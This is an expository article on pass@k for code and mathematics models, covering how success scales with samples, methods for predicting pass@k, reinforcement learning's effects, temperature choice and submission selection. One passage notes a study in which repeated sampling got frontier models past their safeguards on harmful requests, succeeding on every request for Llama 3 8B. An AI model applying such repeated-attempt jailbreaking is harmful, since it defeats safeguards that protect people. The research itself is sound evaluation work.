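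When all models have the same number of attempts, this score ranks them in the same order as their average pass rate, because the formula adds 1 to every model's successes and 2 to its attempts. Its advantage over pass@1 is therefore the interval, which covers error from rerunning the models but not from the choice of problems. The score can be misleading when there are few attempts. A model that solves 97% of problems in one run would score 66%, and one that averages 97% over ten runs would score 89%. The starting assumption suits code benchmarks poorly, since models tend to solve most problems either nearly always or nearly never.

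The evidence comes from simulations and four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per question, and includes no code benchmark. On HMMT 2025, the ranking of 11 models took an average of 44.2 attempts to settle into its final order under the Bayesian score and 69.5 under the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, the ranking had still not reliably settled after 80 attempts.

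However, the "final order" was the Bayesian ranking after all 80 attempts, which is the same as the pass@1 ranking. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the best pass@1, not that it is a poor measure of success over k attempts. The paper's claim that pass@k has no exact variance formula is out of date, since Milletarì and Kundu have derived one.

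An average success rate cannot replace pass@k when the user will make k attempts and can check the results. Wang gives an example in which one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but from seven attempts onwards the first solves more problems, and with enough attempts it will solve nearly all of them. Bayesian methods can still be used, as Verine and colleagues did when they estimated pass@k from few samples, but they have to estimate pass@k itself.

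## How success grows with the number of samples

The table applies the formula for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to an easy, a hard and a very hard problem. The last column gives pass@k for a benchmark with equal numbers of each type.

| Samples (k) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | Benchmark pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 1.0% | 47.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 9.5% | 69.6% |
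| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 87.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a problem's per-sample success rate p is small, the chance of solving it within k samples rises from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold. The value of p only determines where this rise happens, around k = 1/p. The benchmark average climbs more slowly because the rise happens at different budgets for different problems. If success rates were spread evenly across powers of ten, each tenfold increase in k would add roughly the same number of solved problems.

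Each additional sample is expected to add less than the one before. The expected gain from sample k + 1 is the average of p(1 − p)^k over all problems, where p is the chance that a single sample solves a given problem. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for coding agents, made five independent attempts at each issue in a set of software issues. One attempt solved 58.4 issues on average, and the second to fifth attempts added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4.

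The second attempt added only 22% as much as the first, while each later attempt added 61 to 67% as much as the one before. If every issue were equally hard, this fraction would be the same for every attempt. A mix of easy and hard issues produces this pattern because the first attempt solves most of the easy ones and leaves the hard ones.

### Equal pass@1, different pass@k

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem with each sample, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten samples, A has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, while B still has 50%. A model's pass@k on a benchmark therefore cannot be calculated from its pass@1 alone.

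For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same success rate and lowest when the model solves each problem either always or never. Real models fall in between. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, had a pass@1 of 31.9% and a pass@8 of 46.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Its pass@8 would have been 95.4% if every problem had the same success rate. Further training with reinforcement learning raised pass@1 to 43.0% and pass@8 to 60.7%.

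Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. A fine-tuning method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lowered a model's pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 75.7% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned model caught up with the original at two samples.

### The first systematic measurement

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, drew up to a million samples per problem. Later, in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows with the number of samples across many models and tasks. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and on three mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a full agent attempt, they stopped at 250 per issue to save money.

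DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This comparison favours repeated sampling, because a user would still have to find a correct attempt among the 250.

Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of these problems, even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues speculate that this is because their training included less code.

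To describe the curves, the researchers used an exponentiated power law:

log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b

Both constants are negative when pass@k rises towards 100%. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. It would not reach 90% until about 870,000 attempts. This illustrates how slowly such a curve climbs, but two points are far too few for a forecast.

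The formula fitted most models and tasks well, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a benchmark of formal proofs, was a clear exception. Models from the same family tended to have curves of the same shape, shifted along the logarithmic axis. This would happen if, for example, a better model had ten times the success rate on every hard problem, since it would then need a tenth as many samples.

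Errors in the tests also affect these curves. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests sometimes gave different verdicts on the same code, but removing those issues gave similar results. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that the researchers could check, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. On such problems, some of the benefit of extra samples comes from eventually happening to produce the output the tests accept.

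The best systems now score about 97% on the related Verified subset, so repeated attempts can add little there, but they still help current models on harder tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that develop software through a graphical interface, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt (37.9%), 17 within two attempts (58.6%) and 18 within three (62.1%). With so few tasks, the small gain from the third attempt is weak evidence that more attempts would add little.

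### Where the power law comes from

For a single problem, the chance that every sample fails falls exponentially with the number of samples. If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.05, every additional 100 samples divide that chance by about 170. Under a power law the failure rate falls much more slowly, because dividing it by a given factor always requires multiplying the number of samples instead of adding a fixed number. A benchmark can follow a power law even when none of its problems does. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to very hard problems. Most benchmarks contain enough of them to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

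After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with per-sample success rates below about 1/k, so the benchmark's failure rate depends on how many such problems there are. If the density of success rates p near zero is A·p^(b−1), where A and b are positive constants, then the share of problems with rates below 1/k is (A/b)·k^(−b), a power law in k.

The exact calculation averages (1 − p)^k over all problems. For small p this is close to e^(−pk), and substituting z = pk gives

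1 − pass@k ≈ ∫ e^(−pk) · A·p^(b−1) dp = A·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is a constant. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to 1 − pass@k, so the result matches the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted, with −b as the exponent. In the simplest case, a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so b = 1 and pass@k is exactly k/(k + 1).

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. If the failure rate follows a power law at large k, the density of success rates near zero must have this form, given mild conditions.

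A smaller b means that more of the problems are very hard and that the share solved grows more slowly as samples are added. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reports b = 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval and b = 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues released. Halving the share of unsolved problems therefore takes about 8 times as many samples for the HumanEval results and about 320 times as many for the SWE-bench Lite results.

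Exponents from different studies are comparable only if they come from the same formula. The SWE-bench Lite results give an exponent of about 0.21 when the fit uses −log(pass@k), as above, but 0.12 when it uses 1 − pass@k. The two formulas agree only when pass@k is near 100%, far above the 56% in these results.

The per-problem evidence comes from outside coding. Schaeffer and colleagues studied Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several frontier models on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting past the model's safeguards. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of samples. Most models also had the predicted excess of problems or requests with success rates near zero. Llama 3 8B was the one clear exception, and its results support the explanation. Attacks on it succeeded faster than any power law allows, and every request succeeded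 within the budget, so no very hard requests slowed the average.

It is less clear why benchmarks contain this mix of difficulties. The researchers conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose a range of difficulties, and that regular patterns attract more attention than irregular ones.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) matches the curves from Brown and colleagues by assuming that problems vary in difficulty. It matches them about as well at large k by assuming instead that every problem is equally hard and that successive samples become more and more correlated. A good fit to the average curve is therefore not enough to choose between these explanations, but the per-problem results favour the first.

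Levi also allowed for a ceiling below 100%. If a model cannot solve some of the problems, pass@k levels off at the share it can solve, and the power law describes only how pass@k approaches that level.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples drawn

Predicting pass@k for k larger than n, the number of samples drawn per problem, requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a problem's success rate comes from this distribution, the probability of c successes in n samples is

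C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This is called a beta-binomial distribution. The method finds the α and β that make the observed results on all the problems most likely, and then predicts

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 give a pass@1 of 20%, a pass@10 of 46%, a pass@100 of 66% and a pass@1,000 of 78%. Near p = 0, the beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), so the predicted failure rate eventually follows a power law in k with exponent −α.

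The method also distributes its samples unevenly. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. This avoids wasting samples on telling apart success rates such as 0.25 and 0.75, since a model with either rate will almost certainly solve the problem within 1,000 samples. For a simpler estimator, the researchers show that the ideal number of samples for a problem with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 when k = 1,000.

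Choosing problems this way doesn't invalidate the fit, because each choice depends only on results already seen. The attempts must still be fresh and independent, so the method doesn't apply to repair rounds.

#### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers tested the method on problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each, including CodeContests problems from Brown and colleagues. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from much smaller budgets and compared the predictions with results from the full data. Their predictions were the closest overall. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so their typical error was less than a third as large.

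In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 samples in total, the new method's typical error for pass@1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which groups problems into bins by observed pass rate, had errors of about 17 points with equal sampling and 5 with adaptive sampling. The simulation was an easy test for the new method because the success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is itself a beta distribution, and the true pass@1,000 was about 99.9%.

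The comparison with curve fitting is also less decisive than it looks. The researchers fitted log(pass@k) as a straight line against log(k), which often predicted pass rates above 100%. They did not test the accuracy of the formula from Brown and colleagues, which cannot exceed 100% when a is negative. Some of the paper's objections apply to any fitted curve. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and a curve fitted at small k may miss a power law that appears only at larger k.

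On the real data, the researchers found it hard to separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from that of the beta-binomial fit. In simulations, adaptive sampling helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easier ones. It helped little when most problems were hard, because few samples could be saved on the easy ones.

Meir and colleagues estimate just the exponent, b, with a method that needs less compute. It tries every unsolved problem once per round and drops those it solves. The number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round should rise by 1/b per round. Up to 15 rounds on HumanEval gave b = 0.34, the same value as a direct fit to the pass@k curve.

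#### What n samples cannot reveal

Suppose all 100 samples for a problem fail. The table shows how likely that result is at four possible success rates, and what each rate would mean for a much larger budget.

| True success rate | Chance of 100 failures | Chance of success within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 99.995% |

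All four rates make 100 failures very likely, so it is hard to tell from that result which rate is correct. But they imply very different outcomes at 10,000 samples. In general, n failures in a row are good evidence against success rates above about 3/n, but give almost no information about rates far below 1/n.

*Efficient Prediction* illustrates the difficulty with a simulated benchmark in which half the problems have a success rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible. The true pass@1,000 is 50%. With equal sampling, the prediction was too high because the method could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Adaptive sampling corrected the error much faster by concentrating on the unsolved half. A plain beta distribution still assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so its prediction always approaches 100% as k grows.

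Adding more problems does not remove the limit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem can determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the difficulty distribution. Pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. With one sample per problem, models A and B above would each pass half the time on a benchmark of any size, so the results would not show that A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is 50%. A second sample would separate them, since A would pass both times on a quarter of the problems and B on half. But other pairs of models match on the first two averages and differ on later ones, so any prediction beyond k = n depends partly on the assumed distribution.

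## When the better model depends on k

Pass@1 and pass@100 are most sensitive to changes on different problems. If a model's success rate on one problem rises from 0.3 to 0.8, pass@1 for that problem rises by 50 points, while pass@100 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. If the rate on another problem falls from 0.02 to zero, pass@1 falls by only 2 points, but pass@100 falls by 87. A change that concentrates a model's samples on the programs it already generates most often can have both effects, so that the changed model scores higher than the original at k = 1 but lower at k = 100.

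### One temperature or several

Raising the temperature makes a model's samples more varied but less accurate on average, so the best temperature rises with k. The best temperature also differs between models. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex, called Codex-S, on correct standalone functions. For Codex-S, they used a temperature of 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 for the original Codex. They suggest that Codex-S needs a higher temperature at large k because its samples are less varied to begin with.

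Anyone reporting scores for two values of k has to choose between one temperature for both and a separate temperature for each. For example, a hypothetical model might solve each problem in half of a benchmark in 60% of samples at a temperature of 0.2 and 40% at 0.8. It never solves the problems in the other half at 0.2, but solves each of them in 3% of samples at 0.8.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@100 |
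|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 for both | 21.5% | 97.6% |
| Best for each k | 30.0% | 97.6% |

Each of the first two rows gives the results a user would get from one batch of samples. The third row gives the model's best result for each budget, but no single batch would produce both figures. The gap between them combines the effect of more samples with that of a different temperature.

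A fixed temperature can also change which model looks better. At temperature 0, Codex-S would write almost the same program a hundred times, so its pass@100 would barely exceed its pass@1. Tuning the temperature avoids this, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's performance, so evaluators should choose the temperature on separate problems.

Chen and colleagues used both approaches. On HumanEval, they took the best of two or three temperatures for some rival models. On APPS, they used 0.6 throughout and noted that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1. Codex-S has a pass@1 of 37.7% in their main results and 32.2% in a comparison at temperature 0.8, which probably explains the difference.

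### Reinforcement learning on tested answers

Many recent models get part of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During training, the model generates a group of samples for each problem, and a program checks them by running tests or comparing final answers. GRPO, a common version, then makes the samples that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every sample fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time for a problem with a success rate of 0.01, so training mostly strengthens what the model can already do fairly often.

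Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with the base models they were trained from. The RLVR models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% before training to 28.3% after 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

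For code, they tested CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on 12,000 programming problems, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 newer LiveCodeBench problems. They also tested a larger model, DeepCoder-14B, on LiveCodeBench alone, and they report the same pattern as in mathematics. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench for which they list the solved problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once and CodeR1-Zero solved 20. CodeR1-Zero failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not. This is weak evidence of a loss, since a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

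Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new abilities. To test whether the trained models had just become too repetitive, they raised the temperature of those models until the output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The base model was also quite likely to generate the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two mathematics problems.

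Others dispute the conclusion. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes one camp that thinks RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve and another that has evidence of solutions the base model did not produce. It argues that both can happen, depending on how training redistributes probability among possible answers. Another objection is that a model may reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and such lucky guesses affect results more at large k. Yue and colleagues consider this unlikely for code because a guess would have to pass every test, but weak tests can let wrong programs through.

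If the crossing between two models' pass@k curves is real, the curves show which model to choose for a given sampling budget. They cannot establish what a model is able to do in principle, because repeated failure does not prove that success is impossible. Even when a model does succeed, few users could rely on an ability that appears once in 256 attempts.

### Testing whether a crossing is real

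Yue and colleagues set the number of samples equal to the largest k on each curve, so their estimates are least precise at the highest values of k, where the base model's lead appears.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, developed a test for such crossings based on the difference curve

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

with both models attempting the same problems. For a crossing, D(k) must be positive at one budget and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because it is a claim about several points on the curve at once, and neighbouring points reuse the same samples.

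Yang's method calculates how much each problem contributes to the difference between the models at every k. It then multiplies each problem's deviation from the average contribution by a random number, using the same number for that problem at every k, and records the largest resulting fluctuation in the difference curve. Repeating this thousands of times gives a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossing only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

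Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as evidence. Six of the nine curves crossed visibly, but only one crossing passed the test. In that case the band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 points. No crossing passed after a correction for testing several models.

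The other crossings may still be real, because the experiments were often too small to detect them. For ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimates that the test had a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size observed, and that an 80% chance would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helped more than adding samples per problem. For another model, a budget of about a million samples gave an 88% chance of detection when spread over 4,000 problems and 49% when spread over 1,000.

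### How the token limit changes the winner

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. In Yang's mathematics experiments, the base models usually wrote longer responses, so a tight limit hurt them more. The table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. A positive difference means the trained model did better.

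| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

More than half of the trained model's lead at k = 1 disappeared once both models had enough tokens to finish. A study at 8,000 tokens would have missed the crossing that is clear at 32,000. A higher limit does not always help models finish. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its responses at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000, because it often did not stop writing. Two models trained from it kept large leads at every k tested, at least partly because they had learned to finish.

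For a cleaner comparison, Yang drew 128 samples for each of 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Both 1.5B models had supported crossings. DeepScaleR-1.5B led its base model by 7.6 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128, first falling behind between k = 11 and k = 61. ProRL-1.5B went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind, first falling behind between k = 12 and k = 63. Neither 7B model had a supported crossing, and one stayed ahead throughout. Because there were only two models of each size, and they also differed in training, the results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

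The losses came from 33 of the 1,060 problems, which the base model solved at least once and DeepScaleR-1.5B never did. DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 12 that the base model did not. Yang calls the 33 problems "locked" and shows that the crossing disappears when they are removed. This is partly because of how they were defined, since they are all problems on which the trained model did worse. Some of the 33 probably also qualified by chance, because a model with a 1/128 success rate on a problem has a 37% chance of failing in all of another 128 samples.

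Further sampling gives stronger evidence. In an earlier set of 22 locked problems, ProRL-1.5B still failed 13 in all 4,352 attempts. Training also had opposite effects on equally hard problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 samples, but ProRL-1.5B solved one 105 times and the other never. On locked problems, the trained models tended to repeat one wrong answer, often one that was also common in the base model's samples. Training still improved average performance on hard problems.

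Yang also trained several models from the same base and measured them up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200, but only one of these crossings passed the test, and at k = 4,096 the four models solved only 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model. A model trained by imitating correct solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at k = 4,096. Codex-S, also trained on correct solutions, beat Codex by an average across model sizes of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 on pass@100.

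### What the test found on code

Yang found supported crossings only in mathematics. For code, Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B on the 542 problems of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with 64 samples per problem. At 8,000 tokens, each had a higher pass@1 than its base model, and neither had a supported crossing or a supported loss at any k up to 64.

Lowering the limit to 2,000 tokens, with the same models and problems, reversed the ranking and put both trained models below the base model at every k. This limit cut off 50% of the base model's responses and 61 to 82% of those from the trained models, so it hurt the trained models more.

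Yue and colleagues tested different models at limits of 16,000 tokens or more, so these results do not refute their coding claims. A loss could also appear beyond k = 64 or be too small to detect with 542 problems. But no crossing on code has yet passed Yang's test. The software agent trained from Qwen3-Coder-30B, described earlier, also improved at both k = 1 and k = 8. None of these experiments included current frontier models.

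### Training for varied samples

A different reward might preserve the rare successes that ordinary RLVR may neglect. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes training freely only on problems that the base model solves often enough, and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. In a study with 3,000 mathematics problems, this method preserved rare correct answers that ordinary GRPO lost.

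Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) tested other rewards on code in *Beyond Pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, which is unrelated to the *Beyond Pass@k* of Jiang and colleagues. Their baseline rewards every correct sample. A pass@k reward credits a sample only if it is the sole success in its group, because if two programs are correct, the group would succeed without either one. PKPO refines this reward by averaging the credit over many subsets of a larger group. The researchers' own method rewards correct samples and adds a bonus when the programs in a group differ, as measured by JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores changes such as renamed variables.

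The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on TACO, a set of competition-style problems, averaged over five training runs.

| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 25.2% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Pass@k | 15.7% | 35.1% | 49.7% |
| PKPO | 20.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Correctness and variety | 26.5% | 46.7% | 59.0% |

PKPO scores 4.6 points lower than the correctness-only reward at k = 1 but 5.2 points higher at k = 100. The paper's main results, from one training run, show a similar reversal for the plain pass@k reward, which scored 18.4% against the correctness-only reward's 24.0% at k = 1 and 55.4% against 48.9% at k = 100. Averaged over five runs, however, the plain pass@k reward scored lower at both values of k. Its pass@100 had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between training runs, so one trained model is not enough to judge a training method.

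The variety bonus raised pass@100 by nearly eight points with no sign of a drop in pass@1, so a model can improve at high k without getting worse at low k. The bonus works only alongside the correctness reward. When the researchers rewarded variety alone, the programs became more varied but stopped working.

Raising the temperature helped less than training for variety. On MBPP, raising it from 1 to 2 lifted the correctness-only model's pass@100 from 90.0% to 92.4% but lowered its pass@1, while the model trained for variety reached a pass@100 of 99.3% at a temperature of 1. Its pass@1 was also about 17 points higher than the correctness-only model's over five runs, a surprisingly large gain for a variety bonus. MBPP has only three tests per task, so some of the extra successes may be wrong programs that happen to pass. For Olmo3-7B on competition problems from Code-Contest, the bonus left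 pass@100 unchanged at 41.2%, while PKPO reached 45.0%.

The same experiments are also relevant to the claim that base models win at large k. Across three models and three code benchmarks, even correctness-only training raised pass@100 by an average of 10.6 points over the starting models. It raised pass@100 on 24.5% of the problems and lowered it on 5.6%. The starting models had not caught up by k = 100 on these benchmarks, though part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit, as in Yang's experiments.

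## Choosing a few submissions from many samples

Pass@k assumes that a passing sample is always chosen if there is one. Users can't choose this reliably, so pass@k is an upper limit on the success rate they can get from k samples.

Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest mean log-probability, it solved 44.5%. Mean log-probability is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each token in a program. A perfect judge choosing from 100 samples would have reached 77.5%, which is 33 percentage points higher.

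A random pick from the 100 samples would score only 32.2%, the pass@1 at their temperature of 0.8. The likelihood rule gained about 12 points over that, out of a possible 45. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than a random pick, probably because every extra token lowers the sum, which penalizes long programs.

*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists four ways to select programs: using likelihood, comparing the meaning of the program with that of the task description, running the program on tests, and asking an LLM to judge it. In *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) found that simple, high-quality signals work well for ranking programs.

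### Counting samples and submissions separately

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, introduced n@k, a score that includes the selection step. A system draws k samples per problem and may submit only n of them to the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any of the n passes. The system may select submissions by any method that uses only information a human contestant would have, such as the public tests.

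Both the number of submissions, n, and the number of samples, k, have to be fixed. If n were unlimited, a system could submit every sample and solve the problem if any of them passed the hidden tests. Two systems that each make ten submissions may also have chosen them from pools of very different sizes unless k is fixed. AlphaCode's largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems in CodeContests when it chose ten submissions from 1,000 samples, and 34.2% when it chose ten from a million.

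Pass@k is the special case of n@k where n = k, so the system submits every sample. If a system picks its n submissions at random, n@k equals pass@n however large k is, because ten random programs out of a million are no better than ten fresh samples. Li and colleagues confirmed that AlphaCode's solve rate stayed flat as k grew when it chose its ten submissions at random. A useful selection rule therefore scores between pass@n and pass@k.

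To choose submissions, AlphaCode first discards every sample that fails the public tests, which removes about 99% of samples but can still leave thousands. It then runs the remaining programs on new inputs written by a separate model and clusters programs that produce identical outputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. The system submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works best because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways. With 100,000 samples, clustering raised the solve rate from 27.7% to 29.6% on the test problems.

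Allowing more submissions also improved results. In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% with at most ten submissions per problem, and it needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, its average rank was in the top 48.8%, but it needed 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

### Why a filtered pass@1 is not a pass@1

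Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, whose problem statements include three example tests. They drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept those that passed the examples, and called the success rate of the remaining programs "filtered pass@1". In the notation of Li and colleagues, this is 1@1,000.

| Score | Samples | Submissions | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
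| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Pass@100 | 100 | 100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Filtered pass@1 | 1,000 | 1 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| Pass@1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

On the introductory problems, the filtered score is 5.5 times the same model's ordinary pass@1. Anyone who compared it with another model's ordinary pass@1 would mistake the effect of 1,000 times as many samples and access to three tests for a difference in ability. The fair comparison is with the other model's 1@1,000.

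The filter did much better than the likelihood rule did on HumanEval, recovering 89% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@1,000 on the introductory problems, compared with about 27% of the corresponding gap for Codex-S. The benchmarks differ, but the filter uses a program's behaviour on three examples, which is direct evidence of whether it works.

The figures for a perfect judge are only as reliable as the hidden tests, which can accept wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 APPS problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved with 10,000 samples per problem, and checked one accepted program for each by hand. Of these programs, 60% were wrong. The rate was 30% on HumanEval and only 4% on CodeContests, for which they had generated extra tests.

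### OpenAI's system at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks that carry their own points. Contestants may make up to 50 submissions per problem, which limits n to 50. They see their subtask results after each submission and keep their best result on every subtask.

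OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model trained further on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system chose its submissions:

1. **Sampling.** The system split each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 per problem, which would be a several times smaller pool.)
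2. **Writing test inputs.** The model wrote programs that generate random inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until it had 256 per subtask.
3. **Clustering.** It ran every sample on these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on all of them.
4. **Ranking.** Each program received a score from a trained scoring model, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
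5. **Submission.** The system took turns between subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. Once it had solved a subtask, it moved on. It also used the solved subtask to rule out programs for any harder subtask that included it, by discarding those whose outputs disagreed with the solution.

The last two steps use the judge's verdicts, so the system did not choose all 50 submissions in advance. An early verdict could change what it submitted next, as it can for a human contestant.

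The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection system gained only about 28% of the points between the random-submission score and the 10,000-submission score.

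On Codeforces, much of the benefit came from the simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the public tests. This raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214.

OpenAI later ran o3, the successor to o1, on the same six problems. For each problem, it drew 1,024 samples from the full problem statement and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold. OpenAI concludes that o3 no longer needs hand-designed selection, partly because it learned to test its own work. For example, it often writes a slow but simple solution and compares its output with that of a faster program. Some of the selection therefore happens within each sample. But the model and the selection rule changed together, so the scores do not show how much the rule contributed.

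### Open-weight systems and their sample counts

Several models with downloadable weights have since reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) drew 500 samples per problem. It removed programs that failed the sample tests, were too long, or came with a statement that the model had failed, then submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning.

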